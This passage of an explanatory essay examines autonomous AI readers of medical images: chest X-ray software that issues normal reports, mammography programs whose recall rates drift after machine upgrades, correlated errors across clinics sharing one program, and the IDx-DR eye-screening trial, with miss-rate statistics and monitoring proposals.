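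The 120 correct normal reports amount to 7.8% of all the X-rays, about half the low end of Oxipit's range, because most of these hospital patients were ill. Between 1% and 20% of preventive X-rays show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. If one patient in ten had an abnormality and ChestLink performed as well as it did in Denmark, it would correctly report about 25% of the images as normal, and about one in 280 of its normal reports would be wrong. The software is therefore better suited to health checks than to hospital wards, though a missed tumour may go unnoticed for longer in someone who feels well.

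### Whether the software's misses are graver

A miss rate does not show how serious the misses are. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, compared how serious the misses were for software and for radiology reports. They tested a different program, made by Annalise.ai, on X-rays of 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists called 1,231 of the images "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable", a category that included harmless abnormalities. Another radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report.

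The program gives each image a probability of being remarkable, so the researchers could test several operating thresholds. The counts of missed images in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Remarkable X-rays missed | Critical misses | Share of all X-rays correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, strictest threshold | 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 9.1% |
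| Software | 99.0% | About 12 | 12 at most | 17.5% |
| Software | 98.0% | About 25 | 14 at most | 19.6% |
| Software, matched to the reports | 87.2% | 158 | 27 | Not reported |
| Radiology reports | 87.2% | 158 | 14 | Not reported |

When the software and the radiologists had the same number of misses, the software had almost twice as many critical ones (27 against 14), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. More of the radiologists' misses were insignificant (100 against 80). Although the software's misses were more serious on average, at any sensitivity of 95.4% or higher it had so few that no more of them were critical than in the radiologists' reports.

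Plesner's explanation in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* is that radiologists take the patient's condition into account and the software does not. The researchers also note in Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* that the software has no access to earlier images. A radiologist may leave out an old scar because it is irrelevant to a patient's cough, which counts as a harmless miss in a study like this one. If two findings are equally faint, the software is as likely to overlook the important one as the unimportant one.

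The strictest threshold clears 179 unremarkable images with one miss. Moving to 99.0% clears 165 more and adds about 11 misses, or one for every 15 images. Moving from there to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses, or one for every three or four images, so a hospital would gain very little from this last step. One of the images missed at that step would be from a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan.

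Her case also shows a problem with Plesner's claim to RSNA that this method would keep errors below the current standard. Radiologists would still read every image the software forwards, and would presumably miss the same things on them as they do now. On the images it clears, the software can only add misses. Letting it report normal X-rays therefore can't reduce total misses unless radiologists do better on the remaining images, perhaps because they have more time or know that the software found something suspicious. To measure the harm, researchers should count the cleared images on which a radiologist would have caught something.

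### Larger comparisons in Britain

In Birmingham, England, researchers compared the ChestLink software with clinicians' reports on 82,761 chest X-rays. The software classified 9,821 as normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these, and 15 of those cases were clinically significant, or about one for every 650 X-rays the software classified as normal.

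Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a silent trial of a later version of the Annalise program at five NHS hospital sites. In a silent trial, software processes new images as they arrive but has no effect on patients' care. Over 12 months, the program analysed 63,083 X-rays and classified 12,422 as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where a radiologist's report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses.

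Storey and colleagues give a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. But the program would have sent 50,661 of those X-rays to a radiologist. Among the ones it would have cleared, the miss rate was about one in 400, five times as high. At that rate, a hospital that cleared 10,000 X-rays a year would issue about 25 normal reports that missed something important.

Both evaluations treat radiologists' reports as the standard, so they count only the misses that a radiologist caught. If the software and the radiologist both overlooked a tumour, the case counts as a correct normal. In the second Danish study, the one remarkable image that the software missed at its strictest threshold showed a broken rib, which the original report had also missed. A comparison with the report alone would have found no misses at that threshold. Clearing such an image does no additional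 harm today, because the radiologist would also have passed it, but leaving these cases out undercounts the wrong reports that patients would receive.

Nash and colleagues expect autonomous reporting to speed up diagnosis for patients with cancer by giving radiologists more time for abnormal X-rays. A trial at five NHS hospitals, in which software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue, casts doubt on this. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, blamed the waits for scans, clinic slots and meetings that follow the report. Saving radiologists' time could still be a good reason to want autonomous reporting, but patients with cancer may not be diagnosed any sooner.

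### Why studies fail to detect rare errors

ChestLink missed one of 617 critical X-rays in the first Danish study, a rate of 0.16%. Its true miss rate could be several times higher. If a program misses a share m of critical images, the probability that it misses at most one out of n is:

probability of at most one miss = (1 − m)ⁿ + n m (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹

If the program missed 0.9% of critical X-rays, we would expect between five and six misses in 617, with a 2.5% chance of one or none. Because 2.5% is the usual cut-off for a 95% confidence interval, the result is compatible with any miss rate up to about 0.9%, or one critical X-ray in 110.

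This limit applies to critical findings as a group, which consist mostly of common conditions. Testing a program on a rare disease is much harder. Suppose researchers want to show with 95% confidence that a program catches more than 90% of the cases of a disease. If its sensitivity were only 90%, the chance that it would catch all of n cases would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 29 cases. The researchers therefore need 29 cases with no misses. If the disease is present in one X-ray in 10,000, finding that many cases takes about 290,000 images. If the program misses one case, they need 46 cases in total, or about 460,000 images.

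The first Danish study would most likely have contained no case of such a disease, and Storey and colleagues' much larger trial about six. Even if the program had caught all six, its true sensitivity for that disease could be as low as 61%.

Rare diseases are common when taken together. If there were 100 of them, each present in one X-ray in 10,000, about one X-ray in 100 would show one. In a hospital where 72% of X-rays are abnormal, as in Copenhagen, a program that missed all 100 diseases and nothing else would still have an overall sensitivity of 98.6%. The confidence interval for ChestLink's sensitivity in the first Danish study ran from 98.3% to 99.6%, so that result alone cannot rule out that ChestLink misses all such diseases.

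Hospitals could get around the shortage of cases by searching their archives for 29 X-rays of each disease instead of waiting for new ones. This takes less work than reading 290,000 images, and manufacturers could reasonably do it for dozens of diseases. But archives contain only the cases that somebody recognised, so the test would be easier than clinical practice.

Monitoring after installation has the same problem. Radiology departments normally learn about errors when a second person looks at an image and disagrees with the report. Nash and colleagues point out that this check disappears when no radiologist is involved, and they suggest having radiologists re-read a random sample of the images that the software called normal. If a hospital cleared 10,000 X-rays a year and re-read 5% of them, it would find about one significant miss a year at the rate in Storey and colleagues' trial. If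 the rate doubled, it would find two or three, an increase that could easily be due to chance. To notice the change within a year, hospitals would have to pool their results or re-read so many images that they lost much of the saving.

### Findings that the software does not look for

Some abnormalities are not on the list of findings the software checks for. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* tested a chest X-ray program whose "No Findings" result means only that it found none of eight conditions. The Annalise program can detect up to 124 findings, and ChestLink checks for 75, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. These two longer lists cover nearly everything that radiologists usually report, but some abnormalities still fall outside them.

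A chest X-ray also shows parts of the neck, shoulders, spine and upper abdomen. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may notice a swallowed needle or a shoulder bone damaged by cancer, or realise that the image cannot belong to the patient named on it. Nobody asked her to check for these things, and she may never have seen an example before, but she knows roughly what a chest should look like. This check is unreliable, because she may be in a hurry or looking elsewhere, but it can catch problems that nobody listed in advance.

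ChestLink has some protection against unexpected findings. A new infection may cause shadows in the lungs that resemble ordinary pneumonia, which the software looks for. An unusual image may also lower the software's confidence, so that the image goes to a radiologist. But neural networks can assign high confidence to images unlike any they were trained on, so a clinic should test for this by running the software on archived X-rays with unusual findings and counting how many it reports as normal.

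A patient with a normal chest X-ray may still need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan. A radiologist who reads the referring doctor's request can recommend the scan, but software that analyses only the image can't. The referring doctor then has to decide, and may be reassured by the normal report. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, that doctor could ask a radiologist to look at the X-ray.

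### Software that checks signed reports

Oxipit also sells ChestEye Quality, a program that checks X-rays after the radiologist has signed the report. It compares the image with the text of the report and flags the case if it finds something the report does not mention. Like the German alerts for mammograms, it adds a check without removing a reader, but radiologists may become less careful if they expect it to catch their mistakes.

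*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement on 25,104 old X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. One of the researchers was Oxipit's chief medical officer. The software flagged 5,289 cases, or 21%. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed these and judged 47 to be clinically relevant misses. Radiologists at the hospitals confirmed 35 of them, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. The confirmed misses were 25 lung nodules or masses, six small collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). One nodule was in a woman with ovarian cancer whose X-ray the radiologist had reported as normal. A CT scan showed that the cancer had spread to her lung.

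There were about 150 flags for each confirmed miss, but the first review took less than five hours in total, or about three seconds per case. Five hours is little work to help find 35 patients with a relevant missed finding. Such a quick review may also have dismissed some real misses, especially since the reviewer could not see earlier images.

The 0.1% is therefore a minimum. In the first Danish study, critical findings were missing from the radiology reports for about 2.6% of all X-rays. The patients and definitions differed, but much of the gap may come from how each study looked for misses. Chest specialists examined every image in the Danish study, while Topff and colleagues counted only findings that the software flagged and two further reviewers accepted. They also excluded X-rays taken at the bedside, and their method would not detect cases in which a radiologist saw a tumour but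 described it as harmless.

The Kaunas polyclinic has both ChestLink and ChestEye Quality. ChestEye Quality cannot catch the abnormalities that ChestLink misses, because it checks radiologists' reports and an X-ray that ChestLink clears has none. Even if the clinic ran ChestEye Quality on those images, the program would probably miss many of the same abnormalities, because both products come from one company and look for many of the same signs.

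### Software that writes full reports

ChestLink can issue only one kind of report. Newer programs, called generative models, write a full description of any X-ray, including its abnormalities. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a test of such reports for 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and outpatient clinics. Seven chest radiologists found 88.4% of the software's reports acceptable with minor changes at most, about the same as for reports by radiologists (89.2%). But they would have left only 66.8% of the software's reports unchanged, compared with 75.7% of the radiologists'.

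The second figure matters more for autonomous use, where nobody makes the minor changes. The software also found more of the abnormalities that called for further care (81.2% against 59.4%), though it still missed nearly one in five. It raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 81.0% against 93.6%. ChestLink's sensitivity in Denmark was much higher because its task was far narrower and its threshold sent most normal images to radiologists.

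Generative models can also produce reports with made-up details. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* describes the case of a 35-year-old man with fluid around a lung. One model correctly reported the fluid but added a collapsed lung he did not have, and another included a made-up comparison with an earlier image. Most research on these models has taken place outside routine care. Of the 101 studies in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review of software-written medical reports, only five were prospective or set in real clinical work.

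### The 2025 debate

Two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated at RSNA's 2025 meeting whether software should read chest X-rays on its own. Warren Gefter argued that current models are not accurate, reliable, trustworthy or comprehensive enough. Saurabh Jha replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reading them does not require a medical degree. In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*.

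An X-ray often determines who gets a CT scan. The Danish woman with the tumour had a CT because a radiologist had found something on her X-ray. If software had reported that X-ray as normal, she might not have had the scan. Jha is right that doctors often rely on CT scans for the final answer, which makes some X-ray errors less important, but his argument works better for patients who will have a scan whatever the X-ray shows.

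RSNA also asked Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, who thinks AI is not yet ready to work alone. She estimates that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain invented or unsupported statements, and when she compared four models, the rate ranged from 5% to 55%. She expects researchers to solve this soon. She would require "zero hallucination", consistent findings and clear legal rules before software could sign reports.

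Most of Hong's evidence concerns generative models, so it doesn't count directly against ChestLink, which issues only normal reports. Gefter's complaint that the software isn't comprehensive does apply to ChestLink, because its list omits some findings. Demanding no errors would also rule out radiologists, who missed 39 critical findings in the first Danish study. A fairer requirement would be to limit the number of additional misses per 10,000 cleared X-rays, and to re-read enough of those X-rays to check that the limit is met. Hong's demand for legal clarity is harder to meet, since Nash and colleagues report disagreement over whether the manufacturer or the hospital should be held responsible for a mistake.

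## The same automated reader in many clinics

Hospitals that install the same version of a program get the same weaknesses. A program can also start to go wrong at several hospitals at once when something about the images changes. Kelly and colleagues saw this happen in the winter of 2023–24, when they ran Google's mammography program at two London screening services with 12 sites in total.

The program read new mammograms from 9,266 women, but its results did not affect their care. The researchers had used older mammograms, mostly from 2016, to choose an operating threshold for each service. At those thresholds, the program would have recalled two to three times as many women as the human first readers did.

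| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program's recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First readers' recall rate, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Program's recall rate, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First readers' recall rate, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks, the team raised both thresholds to bring the program's recall rate down to at most 2 percentage points above the first readers' rate. Service 1 barely met that target, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points.

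The program apparently distinguished cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, although only 73 women in the new group had cancer, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. Given one breast with a cancer found at screening and one healthy breast, it scored the one with cancer higher about 98% of the time on both the old and the new images. But more healthy women now scored above the old thresholds.

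Both services used the same program, with thresholds based on equally old images. Most of their machines in the older data also came from one manufacturer, Hologic, so a change in Hologic's images could affect both services at once. In the older data from all five English services, the program recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on one Hologic model and 10.9% of those X-rayed on a newer one. Kelly and colleagues believe the newer model's arrival contributed to the shift in London. They also mention that the women screened were different, and that human readers had become less likely to recall healthy women since 2016, which widened the gap. Their study cannot show how much each factor contributed.

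The jump in London was large enough to notice within two weeks, but a smaller one can be easy to miss in weekly figures. Service 1 contributed roughly 400 women a week. At a recall rate of 6.7%, the program should recall about 27, and chance alone could produce anything from 17 to 37. A rise of a quarter, to 34, would fall within that range. Kelly and colleagues found large weekly swings in both the program's and the human readers' results, and warn that these make drift hard to detect.

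### When the mammography machine changes

In Aberdeen, researchers ran a program called Mia on 55,916 mammograms from 2016 to 2019. At the threshold its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set in advance, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had tested Mia on images from several makes of machine but not on the model that Aberdeen used.

Kheiron then used 16,204 of the Aberdeen screens to choose a local threshold. The threshold appeared to work until the researchers looked at the results month by month. Mia flagged 8.3% to 13.2% of women in the earlier months and 23.8% to 38.6% in the later ones. The jump came at a different date on each of four machines. Using data stored with the images, the researchers traced it to a software upgrade on the mammography machines. Mia itself had not changed. The upgrade roughly tripled Mia's recall rate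 but had no obvious effect on the human first readers, whose recall rate and sensitivity stayed much the same.

The researchers could trace the problem partly because the four machines were upgraded on different dates. If all four had been upgraded at once, the jump would have been harder to distinguish from a change in the women attending. With separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade, Mia flagged 13.0% of women and found 277 of 303 cancers. The first readers had recalled 5.4% of women and found 261 of the cancers.

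Too many recalls at least attract attention. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault in eastern Switzerland. They ran a program from the American company iCAD on 22,673 mammograms taken on three models of machine, first with one threshold for all three and then with a separate threshold for each.

| Machine | Flagged, one threshold | Cancers missed, one threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Cancers missed, own threshold |
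|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

(The cancers are those that radiologists had found at screening.)

The program missed more than a third of the cancers on images from the Philips machine. It also flagged so few women there that a clinic manager who looked only at recall rates would probably have been pleased. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the failure. A lower threshold for Philips caught only four of the 12 missed cancers, and Blum and colleagues suggest that clinics may have to stop using such a program on some machines. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so the program might do somewhat worse on new ones.

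*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven factors, including the version of the machine and how firmly it compresses the breast. These affected radiologists as well as software, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. But the Aberdeen figures contain no evidence that radiologists there would have changed their recall rate threefold after an upgrade.

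### One fault in 50 clinics

Suppose 50 clinics use software to read mammograms, and each has a 2% chance per year of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, an average of one clinic a year will have one (50 × 0.02). No clinic has a fault in about 36% of years, exactly one does in about 37%, and five or more do in about 0.3%.

Now suppose all 50 clinics use the same program, and the only possible fault is in the program itself, again with a 2% chance per year. The average is still one clinic with a fault per year. But in 49 years out of 50 no clinic has a fault, and in the remaining year all 50 do.

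The risk to any one patient is the same in both cases, but the common fault is harder to spot by comparing clinics. Say each clinic screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 160 cancers, and the fault cuts this to 128. With chance variation, a clinic without the fault would usually find between about 135 and 185. If one clinic has the fault, its 128 cancers stand out against an average of 160 elsewhere. If all 50 have it, the average drops to 128, and no clinic looks unusual.

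The common fault would show up clearly in the national total, which would fall from 8,000 cancers to 6,400, because chance rarely moves a total of that size by more than about 175. But somebody has to compare the total with earlier years to notice the drop. If the program had the fault from the day the clinics installed it, there would be no earlier year with working software to compare.

Most real faults lie between these extremes. The Aberdeen fault depended on the machines' software version and the Swiss one on the make of machine, so either could affect some clinics in a country but not others. A screening programme should therefore compare results by machine model and software version as well as by clinic.

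### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

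In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The human evaluators err independently, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

If two firms hire in turn and both use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If both use human evaluators instead, the second firm gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. This separate evaluation can find a better candidate than the algorithm's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by adopting it,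 whatever the other does. Yet both firms would do better if neither had it.

In a small example, sharing an algorithm causes only a tiny loss. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, the two people hired are worth an average total of 2.48 if both firms use human evaluators and 2.47 if both use the algorithm. A somewhat better algorithm would remove this loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

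Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on competition, since a firm that hires someone takes that person away from the other firm. It does not carry over to a comparison between clinics, because a clinic that finds a tumour takes nothing away from other clinics. If each woman has her mammogram read at only one clinic, the expected number of missed cancers depends only on how accurate each clinic is, no matter how closely their errors are correlated.

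Shared errors do change the outcome when one patient depends on several readers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied this problem, which they call outcome homogenisation. Their measure is the same ratio as in the paired-error audit of Amoei and colleagues, but for any number of decision-makers:

homogenisation = share of people whom all decision-makers get wrong / product of their separate error rates

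If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their errors are independent, both will miss the same cancer 4% of the time. In the earlier example, both miss it 10.4% of the time, which is 2.6 times the chance level. Two copies of one program with the same miss rate both miss it 20% of the time, which is 5 times the chance level.

Suppose a program misses a tumour on a woman's mammogram, and she takes the image to a second hospital for another opinion. A different reader there might find the tumour, but the same program with the same threshold will give the same answer. By her next screening, the tumour may have grown enough for the program to flag it, but if it is a type the program does not recognise, she again loses the chance that a different reader would find it.

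### Evidence from skin images and commercial software

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether programs that share parts fail the same people more often. Programs trained on the same data reliably did. Results were mixed for programs built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Those results depended largely on how developers adapted the model.

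*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial programs from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that recognised facial expressions, spoken commands or the mood of a text. In all 11 datasets, three competing programs failed on the same items more often than expected by chance.

The medical data consisted of 656 photographs of skin lesions, for which biopsies had established whether the lesion was malignant. Two programs and two dermatologists had judged each photograph. The two programs made more errors in common than chance would predict, and so did the two dermatologists, whose errors overlapped more than the programs' did.

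This finding weakens the argument that human readers bring a variety that software lacks, though it concerns only two people. The two programs compared were also different products, built by separate teams. Two copies of one program would have agreed on every photograph. The skin data are therefore a reason to worry about many clinics using the same product, but give little reason to think that two products are more alike than two doctors.

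The programs' shared errors also varied with skin tone. For patients with the darkest skin, both programs failed at a rate 8.2% above the level expected by chance, while for those with the lightest skin the rate was 1.5% below it. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. The researchers could not examine how the commercial programs were built, but they suggest that shared training data and hard cases both contribute to shared errors. When both dermatologists had judged a photograph correctly, the programs failed together no more often than chance would predict, which suggests that hard cases explain much of the overlap in errors.

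None of this is direct evidence about radiology, where the nearest equivalent is the overlap between human readers and software on mammograms. The Swiss results show a comparable pattern for a make of machine if the program did badly on Philips images because it had seen few of them in training. Every clinic with that machine and program would then have the same weakness, and women who always attended those clinics would be exposed to it at each screening.

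### The case for a common program

An advantage of a fault that many clinics share is that people need to find it only once. If 50 clinics have 50 different faults, each clinic has to find and correct its own with a fiftieth of the data. If they all use the same program, an engineer who learns about the fault from one clinic can correct it for all of them with a software update, which isn't possible with the errors of 50 radiologists.

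The corrected program can also re-read past images. Kelly and colleagues report that half of the London mammograms had a result from the program within 18 minutes of the screening, whereas the typical wait for the first human reader was two days. After a fault, fifty clinics with 20,000 women each would have a million mammograms from the past year to check. The program could re-read all of them, and people would need to look only at those whose result had changed. Radiologists could not re-read that many in a country that is already short of them.

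Human readers also share weaknesses. They learn from the same textbooks and in the same training schemes, and in the English data the estimated correlation between two readers' errors was about 0.55, even after a rough correction for invisible tumours. If many clinics replace one of each pair of readers with the same software, readers may therefore vary more within each clinic but less across the country.

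These advantages depend on someone noticing the fault and telling the others. Toups and colleagues point out that a single decision-maker usually can't see that others are failing the same people, and nobody in particular is responsible for finding out. A manufacturer that receives one complaint may treat it as a local problem.

New versions also do not necessarily correct the errors that matter most. Toups and colleagues followed commercial programs over three years and recorded which mistakes disappeared when a program improved. Cases that all the competing programs also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes the program could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. The Norwegian comparison of two versions of Transpara, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, fits this pattern, since the newer version was no better at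 picking out interval cancers.

### Ways to limit a common fault

Local thresholds are the simplest remedy, and the London and Aberdeen results show that clinics need them. They correct the number of women the program flags but don't improve its ability to recognise a tumour, which is why it still missed eight of the 33 cancers on the Swiss Philips machine. Setting them also takes a lot of data. For Aberdeen, Kheiron needed the images of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and then another 35 because too few had attended since the upgrade. A small clinic might need more than a year to collect that many.

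Setting thresholds by recall rate can also hide missed tumours. If a program stops detecting some tumours, it will flag fewer women, and staff may lower the threshold until the recall rate returns to normal. The program then flags additional women, most of them healthy, in place of those whose tumours it misses. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate because they had no better measure after two weeks, when hardly any diagnoses were available.

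Local tuning goes further by training the program again on a clinic's own images. Kelly and colleagues think this may be necessary after large changes in imaging. It might also make copies less alike, since Bommasani and colleagues found fewer shared failures when developers retrained a whole foundation model than when they trained only a final layer. But if 50 clinics tune their own copies, each version needs its own test, and a correction to one may not work for the rest. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring a program's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. A clinic that finds 160 cancers a year would therefore need about a year to test its version, and the manufacturer might release a new one in that time.

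Using different products at different sites would limit the damage from a fault in any one product. Suppose five products each serve ten of the 50 clinics, and each product has an independent 2% chance of a fault per year. The chance of at least one fault in a given year rises from 2% with a single product to nearly 10%, but a fault usually affects only ten clinics, and the other 40 provide a comparison. The average number of clinics affected is still one a year. The EDITH trial, which assigns programs to centres at random, will create this kind of variety in England while it lasts.

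How much protection this gives depends on whether the products fail independently. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested 11 publicly available image models on tasks such as outlining a bowel polyp or a chamber of the heart. They counted roughly the worst third of results as failures and calculated how many independent models a group was worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between failures)

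Four models with an average correlation of one-third are equivalent to two independent ones. In the five tasks, groups of four different models were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent models on average. Retraining the models for the task did not consistently raise this number. These were general-purpose models with a simple final layer, and none was a commercial product for finding cancer, so the results only suggest that models with different names may still make similar errors.

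As products improve, their errors may also become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models tend to make similar mistakes, though nobody has shown the same for mammography programs. A hospital that wanted a product with different errors would have trouble identifying one because, as far as Amoei and colleagues know, reporting standards for clinical AI do not include how much products' errors overlap on the same cases. An upgrade to a common make of mammography machine could also disrupt several products at once.

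Staged updates would help with sudden changes. In the 50-clinic example, the manufacturer could first install a new version at five clinics, which together screen about 1,900 women a week. If the recall rate rose from 6.3% to 10.9%, these clinics would recall about 210 women in the first week instead of 120, far more than chance could explain. If they began finding one-fifth fewer cancers, the drop would take about three months to show, because they would find about 160 in that time instead of the usual 200.

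Clinics should stage upgrades to their mammography machines in the same way. Better still, they could test the program on the new kind of image before any patient has one, by keeping unprocessed images and applying the new processing software to them. However, the NHS does not routinely store unprocessed mammograms because of the cost, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*.

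### What recall rates cannot reveal

Recall rates depend heavily on how a clinic sets up its software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published studies, found that recalls fell by a fifth after a Danish programme introduced AI and rose by 13% after a Spanish one did. It attributes such differences to where clinics set the threshold and how they settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

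The recall rate can also look normal when clinics miss every tumour of one rare type. Suppose the 50 clinics recall 4% of the million women they screen each year, or 40,000, and find 8,000 cancers. One type makes up 2% of these, or 160. If the clinics stopped finding that type, recalls would fall to 39,840, about three fewer per clinic, and the recall rate would go from 4% to 3.98%. Chance alone can move the number of recalls by nearly 400. Even the national count of cancers found would fall by only 160, which is within the range of chance.

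Starting from diagnosed cancers would be more efficient than having people re-read a random sample. As with chest X-rays, re-reading would help little, since 10,000 mammograms would contain only one or two tumours of the rare type. A national register could record the program's original score for every woman later diagnosed, along with the tumour type and machine model. If the program normally flagged nine in ten cancers of the rare type and then flagged only 20 of 160, the failure would be obvious within a year, even though no single clinic would have seen more than a handful of cases.

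The register could record only cancers that someone other than the program had found. Where a radiologist also reads every mammogram, she will find many of the cancers the program misses at the same screening, provided that she does not read less carefully when the program flags nothing. If the program reads alone, those cancers will not enter the register until the women develop symptoms.

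## Autonomous eye screening and liability for a missed diagnosis

In American primary care clinics, a program called IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives patients a result without a specialist seeing the images. Its maker, which now sells it as LumineticsCore, has agreed to accept liability for its performance. This reassures the doctors who use it, but a patient whose disease the program missed would still have to work out whom to sue and what to prove.

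### The trial behind the 2018 authorisation

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that early treatment can save the sight of people with diabetic retinopathy, but that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, created the IDx-DR system so that people could be screened where they already go for diabetes care.

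A staff member takes two photographs of each retina. One algorithm checks their quality within seconds, so the staff member can retake any bad ones. Other algorithms search for particular signs of damage, such as small bleeds, and the program combines their findings and reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. If the photographs remain poor, it reports "insufficient quality" instead.

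Abràmoff's company, IDx, paid for the trial, which in 2017 enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, and readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the program's results. This was a demanding standard, since the readers could see parts of the retina that the program's photographs left out. An outside firm locked the program and held the results until the trial ended, which limited the company's influence.

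Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the program flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the goals of 85% and 82.5%. But the confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below the goal. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

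Most of the 25 people the program missed had less advanced disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, or 47 of 51 when the readers also used the scans. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard, although those studies involved different patients.

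The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's summary, the authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only photographs from one model of camera. Clinics must refer every patient the program flags. If the program gives no result, they must repeat the test at once or refer the patient.

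The program looks only for retinopathy, and clinics are not allowed to use it to look for other diseases. In the trial, it did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can accompany macular degeneration. "Not detected" may still have been the correct result for all 19. A patient who later lost her sight to glaucoma would have little ground for complaint against the maker, but she might have a complaint against a clinic that let her think she had had a full eye examination.

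### Performance in ordinary use

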